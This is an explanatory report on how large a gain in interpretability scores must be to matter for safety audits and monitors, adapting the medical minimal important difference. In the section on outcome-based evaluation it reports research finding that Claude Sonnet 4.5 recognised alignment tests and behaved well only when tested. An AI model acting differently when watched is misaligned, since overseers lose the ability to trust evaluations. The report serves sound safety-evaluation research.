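# What size of improvement in interpretability metrics matters for safety

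## Interpretability scores and the minimal important difference

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by looking at what happens inside it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the internal parts and steps that produce a particular behaviour, and they score their explanations to compare methods. A paper might report that faithfulness, which measures how closely an explanation reproduces the model's own outputs, rose from 0.85 to 0.88. The new explanation is better by that measure. But an auditor searching a model for hidden or unintended behaviour needs to know whether the new method would find a fault that the old one missed, and the two scores don't show this.

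Gains of about this size appear in real results. A 2025 community competition invited teams to beat existing methods on a shared benchmark. One entry raised a score from 86% to 89% on the model Qwen-2.5, and another score from 91% to 94% at the best layer of Llama-3.1. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the gains over the earlier best method as "significant". Their results table gives no error bars, and the competition had no auditing task, so a reader cannot tell whether the gains would hold up if the experiment were repeated, or whether they would matter.

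The field has no agreed way to answer the second question. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose many scores but concede that thresholds for success on them "may lack theoretical grounding". Medical researchers had the same problem with questionnaires about breathlessness or pain, because nobody could readily say whether an improvement of half a point mattered. They addressed it with the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change in a score that is worth acting on. Whether this approach works for interpretability depends a good deal on what the scores measure.

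### Circuits and ablation

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It then produces a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The model's activations are the intermediate numbers its layers compute for a given input. Two kinds of component do most of the computing: attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour.

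*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example. It studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence that first names Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the other name to the output.

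To check such a claim, researchers run the circuit alone by ablating every component outside it, which means overwriting the component's activation with a value that carries no useful information about the current input. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. Later components may rely on the usual average level of that activation, so a zero can do more damage than the loss of information alone would. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

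They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar and lost the information about which name was repeated. Resampling ablation replaces the activation with the component's activation on one other input, for example the same sentence with different names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the 2025 competition, evaluates circuits this way. The argument for it is that the component then takes only values that it really would take.

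The choice of ablation method can change a circuit's faithfulness score even when the circuit stays the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports a re-test of the Mary and John circuit in which resampling gave systematically lower faithfulness than mean ablation. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of reference sentences used to compute the mean.

### Scores for circuits

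Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The full model scored 3.56. Ablating everything outside the circuit changed the score by 0.46, or 13%, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

That percentage treats a logit difference of zero as the floor. Mueller and colleagues use a normalised share, which takes as its floor whatever the model achieves with every component ablated:

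faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the "empty circuit" in which nothing is left running. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model.

The figures for Mary and John make a convenient worked example. Wang and colleagues give no value for the empty circuit, so suppose that it is 0.50. The circuit's own logit difference is 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and therefore

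faithfulness = (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60 / 3.06 = 0.85

If the empty circuit were at 1.00 instead, the same circuit would score 0.82. Changing the baseline can therefore move the score by as much as the gain a paper might report.

A better circuit that scores 0.88 would have a logit difference of 3.19, an increase of 0.03 × 3.06, or about 0.09. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so on a sentence with exactly the average difference, the odds for Mary over John would rise from about 22 to 1 to about 24 to 1. The full model's odds are 35 to 1. Counting only the two names, the circuit's probability for the right one would rise from 95.7% to 96.1%. It is hard to think of a decision that this change would affect. Still, an average can hide a small group of sentences on which the circuit's answer changes from wrong to right, and for some purposes those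 sentences would matter most.

The other common basis for faithfulness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL faithfulness = average over inputs x of Σ P(t | x) · log( P(t | x) / Q(t | x) )

The sum runs over every possible next token t, where P is the full model's probabilities and Q is the circuit's. Zero means identical outputs, lower is better, and there is no upper limit. The two kinds of score can lead to different conclusions about the same circuit. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half of its probability goes to other tokens. The logit difference includes only one of those tokens, the wrong name, while the KL divergence includes all of them. A gain of 0.03 on one score therefore has no fixed equivalent on the other.

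Scores also depend on what counts as "the circuit" during the test. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models and evaluated them at two levels of detail. In the coarse version, every outgoing connection of a selected component stays on. In the fine version, only the connections that the search method picked stay on. The coarse version inflated the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Three points is very little by comparison, and readers comparing scores across papers have to check this setting first.

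Faithfulness is also easy to raise by adding components, since a circuit that contains the whole model scores exactly 1. Researchers therefore want circuits to be minimal, with no components that they could do without. The obvious test is to remove each component in turn and see what happens, but models have spare parts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. Their minimality score for a component v allows for this by first removing a chosen set K of other components:

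minimality score of v = | F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K) |

F is again the average logit difference, and "∖" means "without". A component belongs in the circuit if, for some choice of K, removing it clearly changes F. Every head in the circuit met this criterion, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the full model's logit difference. Whether a 1% effect is enough to include a head is a small example of the MID question.

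Mueller and colleagues account for minimality by computing faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They summarize the resulting curve with two area-based scores, one of which is the area between the curve and the line at 1. A score of 0 is best, and random circuits get about 0.7. On the task with the two names, the best methods get between 0.01 and 0.03, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

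A circuit can be faithful and small and still leave out part of the mechanism, so some papers add a score for completeness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model running. If the circuit is complete, none of the behaviour should remain. Wang and colleagues use a harder test, in which they remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model and check that the two still perform alike. The two did perform alike after random removals, but a deliberate search found removals after which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So a circuit with 87% faithfulness failed the stricter test almost as badly as a circuit can. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no other route to some behaviour needs evidence of completeness, which a rise in faithfulness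 does not provide.

### Scores for hypothesised mechanisms and for features

Circuit scores show where a computation happens, while interchange intervention accuracy tests a claim about what the computation is. The researcher first writes the proposed mechanism as a small program with named variables, then picks out the internal state of the model that is supposed to hold one of those variables.

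Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The hypothesis is that the model carries the one when it adds. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the program runs on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The experimenter then runs the model on 17 + 25 and overwrites the state that supposedly holds the carry with the state from 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, that pair of inputs counts as a success.

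interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which model and program agree after the swap / all pairs tested

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines the score formally, with 100% meaning that the program is a perfect abstraction of the model. The score can expose a wrong explanation that ordinary testing would miss. For example, a small network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the right output on all four of its possible inputs. There are 32 possible swaps, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two variables. Six of them fail, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

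The gains from 86% to 89% and from 91% to 94% in the 2025 competition were on this score. The winning method used a flexible non-linear function to find the state that holds the variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions can find almost anything, including variables that the model does not use. Some of the improvement, whatever its size, may therefore come from the function and give an auditor no information about the model. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the gain as a better explanation.

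The last family of scores belongs to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. In the basic design that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list of feature strengths h, mostly zeros, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises

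‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

The first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes using many features, and λ sets the balance. To see how much the rewriting costs the model, researchers substitute x̂ for x while the model runs and measure how well it still predicts text:

loss recovered = (loss with SAE − loss with zero ablation) / (original loss − loss with zero ablation)

Loss is the model's average prediction error. The formula has the same form as the normalised share above and the same weakness of depending on its baseline. Suppose the original loss is 2.5, the loss with the SAE is 2.7, and the loss with zero ablation is 10.5. The SAE then recovers 7.8 / 8.0, or 97.5%. The score is this high only because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. A less damaging baseline such as mean ablation, which Barez and colleagues also allow, would usually lower the score without any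 change to the SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that small gains in this kind of fidelity may not lead to better features or better results on later tasks. In their extreme example, an SAE with unlimited features, exactly one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

### What auditors and monitors decide

These scores may matter for two safety tasks. The first is auditing, in which people or automated agents investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. The result helps decide what to do with the model as a whole, such as whether to release it, retrain it, restrict its use or keep looking. Nobody knows all the faults in a real model, so researchers test audits on models they have deliberately trained to have a particular hidden behaviour, which gives them a known right answer. The natural measure of a tool is then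 uplift, which is how much better the same auditor does with the tool than without it.

A monitor is a detector that flags suspect activity for review while a model is in use. It informs a decision about one exchange or action, which the operator can allow, block or send to a person. How much harmful activity the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises are what matter here.

An interpretability score can be closely linked to either outcome or not linked at all. An auditor who reads through SAE features to find a concealed goal depends directly on the quality of those features. A monitor that consists of a simple classifier on the model's activations may not use any circuits, in which case improving circuit faithfulness could not change what it catches.

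Barez and colleagues include measures that are closer to the outcomes. Their "explanation utility" is the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the probability without it. "Debugging utility" is the same difference for fixing errors. Both measure uplift. They are expensive because they need human subjects, which is one reason to find out how much a change in a cheap automatic score matters.

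### The minimal important difference

Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt introduced the minimal important difference in 1989 in connection with a questionnaire for people with chronic lung disease. Their definition, quoted by Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues (2020) in *How is the minimal clinically important difference established*, is the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would call for a change in their treatment, provided that side effects and costs do not prevent it. The original name was minimal *clinically* important difference, but later authors dropped "clinically" to put the patient's judgement ahead of the clinician's. The version in Schünemann, Akl and Guyatt (2006), in *Interpreting the results of patient reported outcome measures in clinical trials*, also covers changes for the worse.

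The second part of the definition makes the MID useful here because it ties a score to a decision and to the drawbacks of acting on it. A gain in faithfulness that would not change any auditor's verdict or any developer's choice of tool falls below the MID, however reliably it was measured.

Statistical significance concerns whether a difference is likely to be more than chance, while practical significance concerns whether it is large enough to matter. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a trial of a psoriasis drug in 553 patients. Scores on a skin-related quality-of-life questionnaire improved by 4.4 points with the drug and 1.8 without it, and the probability of so large a gap by chance alone was below 1 in 10,000. Most doctors would still not know whether a patient would notice the difference, and they would find little help in the trial report. For three other questionnaires,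 on lung disease, asthma and heart failure, research puts the minimal important difference (MID) at 0.5 on a seven-point scale, so a doctor can compare a result with that threshold.

Interpretability test cases are often easy to generate, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose two methods have interchange intervention accuracies of 0.85 and 0.88, and the scores are independent proportions. With 50 test pairs each, the gap is less than half a standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs each, it is right at the conventional 5% significance threshold, and with 10,000 it is six standard errors. The competition's test sets had 50 multiple-choice questions but 1,000 addition problems, so roughly the same gain could be statistically significant on addition but not on multiple choice, even though it would be equally useful to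 an auditor on both.

Clinical researchers also distinguish a change within one patient from a difference between the averages of two groups, and they set different thresholds for each. A fall of 2 mm Hg in blood pressure is trivial for one person and may be within measurement error. *How a well-grounded minimal important difference can enhance transparency of labelling claims* points out that the same average fall across a whole population can mean many fewer strokes. For a thyroid questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, *Determining minimal important change for the thyroid-related quality of life questionnaire ThyPRO* puts the important change at 6.3 to 14.3 points for groups and 8.0 to 21.1 for individuals, depending on the scale. Confusing the two kinds of threshold leads to wrong conclusions about treatments, such as the error described in the title of *Treatment effects in orthopaedic trials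 are underestimated by applying patient‐level PRO thresholds*.

A group average also doesn't show who benefits. In a trial of breathing rehabilitation that Schünemann and colleagues describe, the treated group did better by 0.6 points on average, just above the MID of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.03, so the average benefit was clearly above zero but not clearly above the MID. Some treated patients improved by much more than 0.6 points, and some got worse.

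Published interpretability scores are mostly averages over prompts, layers or tasks, while an auditor usually has one model and one suspicion to check. Results can vary widely between cases. On Llama-3.1, the non-linear method from the 2025 competition beat the previous best method by 1 point at locating the answer to a multiple-choice question, and by 12 points at locating the country that a city belongs to. An average over such tasks would hide this difference. A threshold for interpretability would have to specify whether it is for choosing a standard tool for many audits or for interpreting the result of a single audit.

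Anyone defining a minimal important difference for interpretability scores would also have to distinguish it from the minimal detectable change, which is the smallest difference between two measurements that noise alone is unlikely to produce. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, a review of terminology in medicine, quotes repeated complaints that researchers still mistake the detectable change for the important one. A very precise instrument can detect changes that nobody cares about.

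Methods for setting an MID fall into two main families. Anchor-based methods set the MID by observing how much the score changes when an anchor changes, where an anchor is an outside outcome whose importance people already accept. Distribution-based methods set the MID from the spread or measurement error of the score alone. Of the 47 studies that Mouelhi and colleagues reviewed, 41 used an anchor, most often the patient's own report of feeling better or worse. An auditor can't take an AI model's report about itself at face value, so the anchor would have to come from the safety task, such as whether the auditor found the planted behaviour or whether the monitor caught the harmful request.

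## The view that a gain must change a safety outcome

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and later concluded that the improvements had taught it very little. The team found designs that reconstructed a model's activations with less error at the same level of sparsity, but did not know how to interpret that result, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but nobody expected to achieve it, and it was unclear what a lower but nonzero error would allow anyone to do. Nanda and colleagues ask "What error do we need", the question a MID would answer, but give no figure.

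Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The metrics were mediocre but gave the team numbers to try to raise, and Nanda recalls wondering whether raising them was really helping. The team now counts an interpretability result as progress when it helps somebody do something that matters for safety.

### The case for judging by outcomes

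The team tests its work on what it calls proxy tasks, which have a checkable result, can be attempted on today's models, and stand in for a safety goal that researchers cannot yet test directly. Nanda and colleagues write that a good proxy task provides "empirical feedback that stops you fooling yourself". In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it.

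The team learned things from proxy tasks that it had not learned from reconstruction scores. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. SAEs did well when researchers did not know what they were looking for, as in the search for a hidden goal, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already had a concept they wanted to detect or change. The team cut back its SAE work as a result, and Nanda and colleagues doubt they could have made that decision with any confidence without the proxy tasks.

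Their main illustration is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. An auditor who relied on the 0% figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so the technique changed what the audit found. SAEs, which the field had put considerable effort into, did no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda and colleagues note that the subtraction itself could have introduced some of the misbehaviour. They don't believe it did, but they want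 researchers to check.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, worries in *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* (2025) that an apparent insight into a model may be an illusion, or may be true but unimportant. Marks illustrates the first worry with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification, such as a bird's outline, eye and beak. When researchers tried the technique on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the maps were just as convincing. For the second worry, Marks imagines discovering that GPT-2's internal representation of one phrase is 1.00001 times as large as it should be, a fact nobody could use.

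Success at a practical task is evidence against both problems, but Marks adds that the interpretability method has to beat the best method that doesn't use interpretability, given the same data and access. For example, one of his own methods removed the influence of gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions. It looked good until he learned that deleting the gendered words from the training data worked about as well.

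The requirement that a gain change a safety outcome affects any minimal important difference (MID). Suppose a better interpretability score raises an auditor's success rate from 35% to 45%, but an auditor who only questions the model succeeds 50% of the time. The gain is large, but it should not change anyone's choice of tool, because questioning the model still works better.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand of the whole field. They argue that interpretability lacks suitable evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and they call comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve". Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

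The idea dates back to at least 2023, when the researcher Stephen Casper said on the podcast AXRP that he wanted more engineering applications, partly because they would show whether the field was making progress. It has since gained support inside the leading companies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

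Scores are still necessary when outcomes are the standard. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that turns a model's activations into text and back again. They trained it to reduce reconstruction error, because training requires a number that a computer can calculate repeatedly. They then tested whether it helped in audits, and it did. Someone improving such a tool would want to know how far reconstruction error must fall before audits get noticeably better.

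Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Running proxy tasks is slow, so a researcher with hundreds of versions of a method can compute a score for each but usually can't run a full audit of each. Nanda and colleagues would stop treating reconstruction error as a target at all. A less drastic option is to keep the quick score and measure how large a gain in it corresponds to a given improvement in the task, as medical researchers do with anchors.

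### How the anchor-based method works

In a typical anchor-based study, patients fill in a questionnaire twice, for example before and after treatment, and the difference between the two results is each patient's change score. At the second visit, patients also say whether they feel worse, the same, a little better or much better. The researcher uses this answer, called the anchor, to work out what change score corresponds to a small but real improvement.

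The first step is to choose an anchor. Zhang, Xi and Huang (2023), in *The anchor design of anchor-based method*, reviewed 340 studies and found that 337 used a subjective anchor, such as the patient's own rating, and 20 used an objective one, such as a laboratory result. They prefer objective anchors because patients misremember how they felt before. If no objective anchor exists, they recommend another questionnaire whose MID is already known or, failing that, a simple rating of change. They advise against using an item from the questionnaire under study as the anchor, since it would not be an outside check.

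The next step is to test whether the anchor and the change score are correlated. If they aren't, the average score of the patients who feel a little better has no useful meaning. A common requirement is a correlation coefficient above 0.3, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Almost half of the studies in the review did not run this test.

Researchers can then calculate the MID in several ways. The most common is the mean-change method, which takes the average change in score among patients who report a minimal improvement. A variant subtracts the average change in score among patients who report no change. If the first group improved by 3.1 points on average and the second by 0.9, the mean-change method gives an MID of 3.1 and the variant gives 2.2.

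A second approach treats the change score as a diagnostic test for improvement. For each possible cut-off, the researcher calculates the sensitivity, which is the share of improved patients whose change reaches the cut-off, and the specificity, which is the share of other patients whose change falls short of it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the two trade off across cut-offs, and the minimal important difference (MID) is often the cut-off with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 50 patients improved and 50 did not. If 40 of the improved patients and 10 of the others reach a cut-off of 3 points, sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. If 45 of the improved patients and 20 of the others reach a cut-off of 2 points, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 60%. The average is 80% at 3 points and 75% at 2 points, so 3 is the better choice.

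The predictive method uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

log( π(c) / (1 − π(c)) ) = a + b · c

Here π(c) is the probability that a patient with change score c reports an improvement, and a and b are constants that the regression estimates from the data. The MID is the value of c at which π(c) equals the overall share of patients who improved. At that value, knowing a patient's change score doesn't change the estimated probability that they improved.

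Estimates of the minimal important difference (MID) can vary widely with the anchor, the method and the group of patients. Zhang and colleagues found published MIDs from 2 to 17.4 points for the physical score of the SF-36, a widely used general health questionnaire.

### Thresholds that shift with the sample

Some of this variation comes from the calculation methods. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, start from the requirement that an MID should not depend on how well the treatment in the original study worked, because doctors use it to judge many different treatments.

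To test this, Vach and Saxer simulated studies in which patients always translated changes in score into ratings in the same way. A patient whose score had changed by 2.5 points had an even chance of reporting an improvement. They varied only the distribution of the changes, with averages from 0 to 6 points and several amounts of spread. For each distribution, they simulated 1,000 studies of 123 patients and calculated the average MID by six methods. The table shows how the average MID varied as the average change in score rose from 0 to 6 points.

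| Method | MID when change scores are close together (standard deviation 2) | MID when they are widely spread (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 0 to 4 | 0 to about 1.5 |
| ROC cut-off and predictive method | below 1 to above 5 | below 2 to 4 |
| Predictive method with a correction | about 1 to about 4.5 | about 2 to about 3 |
| Point at which half of patients report an improvement | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |

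The sixth method, the difference between the "minimal improvement" and "no change" groups, depended mainly on the spread and ranged from 1 to 4.

The cause is easiest to see in the predictive method. Suppose the log-odds of reporting an improvement rise by 1 for every point of change, and the odds are even at 2.5 points. The predictive MID is then 1.1 if 20% of the patients in a study improve and 3.9 if 80% do. The MIDs differ only because the treatment was more successful in the second study, since patients in both studies judge their health in the same way.

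The 50% point avoids this problem because it comes directly from the curve π(c), which does not depend on how many patients had large changes. Vach and Saxer don't claim that this makes it the right threshold. They point out that a rule that always set the MID at 10 would be just as stable, and that the 50% could be some other percentage.

For interpretability, the equivalent of an effective treatment is a new method that raises scores a lot. Suppose one research group calibrates faithfulness on pairs of methods that differ by about 0.02, and another on pairs that differ by about 0.20. With the mean-change, ROC or predictive method, the second group would tend to report a larger MID, even if auditors benefited equally from faithfulness in both studies. The threshold would then partly reflect how fast the field had been improving. A study of interpretability scores would do better to estimate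 the whole curve and derive any threshold from it.

### Judging whether an estimate is credible

Devji and colleagues developed the standard checklist for anchor-based MIDs. Its five core questions ask whether

- the patient, or a necessary stand-in, responds directly to both the questionnaire and the anchor;
- the anchor is easy to understand and relevant to patients;
- the anchor correlates well with the questionnaire;
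- the estimate is precise, which mostly depends on the number of patients;
- the cut-off on the anchor represents a difference that is small but still important.

One of four further questions that apply to patients' ratings of their own change is how much time passed between the two measurements. *Selecting the optimal MIC for five patient-reported outcome measures* explains that patients can often remember an earlier state of health for up to four weeks, so estimates over longer periods are less credible.

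Many published thresholds do badly on these questions. *The Meaning and Reliability of Minimal Important Differences*, a review of dermatology scores, examined 29 MIDs and found no mention of a correlation with the anchor for 17 of them and too few patients for 10. Barbosa-Silva, Calixtre and colleagues (2024), in *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed questionnaires on urinary incontinence and rated every anchor-based estimate as having low credibility. Their rule was strict, since one negative answer was enough for a low rating, and the checklist has no official scoring system. Still, interpretability researchers who want to borrow from medicine should probably start with the checklist rather than the usual practice.

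They would have to adapt it, as *A systematic review of minimum important changes for generic multi-attribute utility instruments* did. That review dropped the questions about who responds and whether the anchor is understandable, because they were not relevant to its analysis, and added others on reporting.

### Patients and anchors in an audit

A patient has the illness, notices the improvement and receives the treatment, but an audit divides these roles among several participants. The auditor uses the tool to examine the target model, the developer acts on the findings, and the model's users or the public suffer if the auditor misses a fault. Auditors could rate how much a tool helped them, much as patients rate their health, but these ratings would be a weak anchor because a meaningless explanation can look very convincing, as happened with saliency maps.

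The change of treatment in the MID's definition has a clearer equivalent, such as a developer deciding to delay a release because of an audit. Three anchors look usable.

Whether the auditor finds a planted behaviour is an objective anchor, the kind Zhang and colleagues recommend most strongly. But in the game with the hidden goal, the auditors had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, and Nanda and colleagues note that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A rise in an SAE's score might make little difference to an auditor who can succeed by searching the text.

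Orgad and colleagues define an action as a human decision, made in response to an insight, that "would not have been taken otherwise". This definition is the closest match to that of the MID, but applying it requires knowing what people would have decided without the insight. Reviewers could record a verdict before and after seeing the interpretability evidence, or an experimenter could give the evidence to a random half of them. Either way, the experimenter would need to know the right answer, because bad evidence also changes decisions.

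A study could measure the reviewer hours saved. Orgad and colleagues include the speed of human decisions and the cost of monitoring among their suggested measures. Each audit produces a number of hours, which carries more information than a yes or no, so a study might need fewer audits. But an audit may be quick because the auditor stopped too early, so saving time is a benefit only if the audit is at least as accurate as a slower one.

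For a monitor, the natural anchor is the share of harmful requests that it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.

Researchers also have to choose a study's unit of analysis. In medicine, the change score and the anchor are both measured for the same patient. In interpretability, a faithfulness score is usually measured for a tool applied to a particular model, while success or failure is measured for a single audit. A hundred audits with the same tool on the same model would give a good estimate of that tool's success rate, but not of the effect of a higher score, because the score would be the same in every audit. Estimating that effect requires many combinations of tools and models.

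Automated auditors have an advantage over patients here because an experimenter can run the same AI agent on the same target model twice, with a different tool each time, without giving the second run any memory of the first. The difference between the two tools' scores then serves as the change score, and the anchor is whether the second run succeeded where the first failed.

The threshold for choosing a standard tool for many audits would probably be lower than the threshold for a single audit, as with groups of patients and individual patients. In *On the use of meaningful score regions to interpret treatment effects*, Trigg and Bocell (2026) argue that a group threshold can't realistically be higher than an individual one.

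Trigg and Bocell also show a problem with anchors that have only a few broad categories. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests comparing a drug's average effect with the width of a category such as "mild" or "moderate". On a heart-failure questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the widest of four categories must span at least 25 points. Yet the FDA has allowed three heart drugs to report effects of 9 to 14 points on their labels, presumably because those effects mean something to patients. Audits usually have two categories, success and failure. If a gain in a score had to move the average audit from failure to success, almost no real improvement would qualify.

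### A worked example with invented data

There appears to be no published anchor-based MID for any interpretability score. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that automated auditors examine a large number of target models, each with one planted behaviour. They use tools of the same general kind but of different faithfulness. When faithfulness is 0.70, they find the planted behaviour in 35% of audits, and when it is 0.80, they find it in 45%. The logistic curve through these two points has the slope

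b = [ log(0.45 / 0.55) − log(0.35 / 0.65) ] / (0.80 − 0.70) = (−0.201 + 0.619) / 0.10 ≈ 4.2 per unit of faithfulness

Suppose the developer decides that switching tools is justified only if the success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points. Going from 35% to 40% raises the log-odds by 0.214, so faithfulness has to rise by 0.214 / 4.2, or about 0.05. Going from 45% to 50% takes almost the same gain. The MID is therefore about 0.05 in this range.

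A gain from 0.85 to 0.88, like the one at the start of the report, would fall short. If the curve continues that far, the success rate would rise from about 50% to about 53%.

This calculation differs from the usual clinical one because it uses the level of the score instead of a change in it. On the same curve, the tool would succeed 50% of the time at a faithfulness of 0.85. That figure would help a developer who wants a tool that succeeds more often than it fails, but it is not a minimal important *difference*.

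The MID of 0.05 also applies only where success is neither very rare nor very common, because a logistic curve is steepest in the middle. With harder targets, the success rate might start at 5%, and raising it to 10% would take a gain in faithfulness of 0.18 if the slope were the same. A single MID would therefore be wrong for many auditing tasks.

The estimate also has problems under the credibility checklist, starting with precision. If the 35% and 45% each came from 1,000 independent audits, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 2.4 to 6.0, and the MID could be from 0.04 to 0.09. With 100 audits at each level, the interval for the slope would include zero, and the data would not support any MID.

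The correlation between faithfulness and success in individual audits is also weak. With equal numbers of audits at the two faithfulness levels, it is about 0.10, well below the 0.3 that clinical researchers ask for. This is partly because the two faithfulness scores are close together and partly because many other factors affect whether an audit succeeds. If the researcher averaged each tool's results and compared many tools, the correlation could be much higher. That would support using the score to choose between tools, but the score would still predict individual audits poorly.

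The slope also may not describe cause and effect. Perhaps the tools with a faithfulness of 0.80 were newer and easier to use. Randomly assigning auditors to tools would not remove this problem, because ease of use comes with the tool. The researcher would have to compare tools that differ in faithfulness and in as little else as possible. Even then, how a tool reached its score would matter. Adding components to a circuit raises its faithfulness but also gives the auditor more to read, so a gain of 0.05 from a larger circuit could be worth less than the same gain from better-chosen components.

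### Who decides that five points matter

One objection is that the example assumes its most important number. The regression converted 5 percentage points of success into 0.05 of faithfulness, but the data did not show that 5 points was the right improvement to require. On this view, the method still depends on an arbitrary threshold, set on the anchor instead of the score.

The objection is right that someone has to choose the threshold, and this is true in medicine too. A researcher who sets it at the average score of patients who feel "a little better" has decided that "a little better" is enough. Trigg and Bocell say that data alone are unlikely to settle the threshold for differences between groups, and that choosing it will take subjective judgement.

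But that choice is much easier to make about the anchor than about the score. Few people could say whether a 0.05 gain in faithfulness is worth a month of engineering work. A manager responsible for releases can at least form an opinion about whether finding five more planted behaviours in every hundred audits is worth it, based on the consequences of missed faults and false alarms. People can also debate that opinion without knowing how to calculate faithfulness.

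Mouelhi and colleagues describe the Delphi method, in which experts see the results of a trial and each estimate the minimal important difference (MID). The organisers send the average back to the experts, who may revise their estimates, and repeat this until the experts agree. A panel of auditors and developers could use the same method to estimate the MID for success rates instead of scores.

Researchers can also publish the curve along with any threshold, which leaves part of the choice to the reader. In the invented example, a developer who needs an improvement of 10 points could see from the curve that it takes a gain of about 0.10. Vach and Saxer recommend something similar for clinical trials. Depending on how steep the curve is, a treatment effect of twice the 50% point might mean that 70% of patients would report an improvement or that 90% would, and the threshold alone doesn't show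 which.

The method can't guarantee that the anchor will keep its meaning. Finding five more planted behaviours in a hundred audits may not correspond to finding five more real faults. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to adjust or replace a proxy task once it stops tracking the real goal, and a new task would need a new MID. Publishing an MID could also give developers a reason to raise faithfulness by 0.05 in whatever way was easiest, including ways that don't help auditors. Researchers would have to repeat the calibration from time to time with the tools then in use.

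## The view that a gain must first exceed measurement noise

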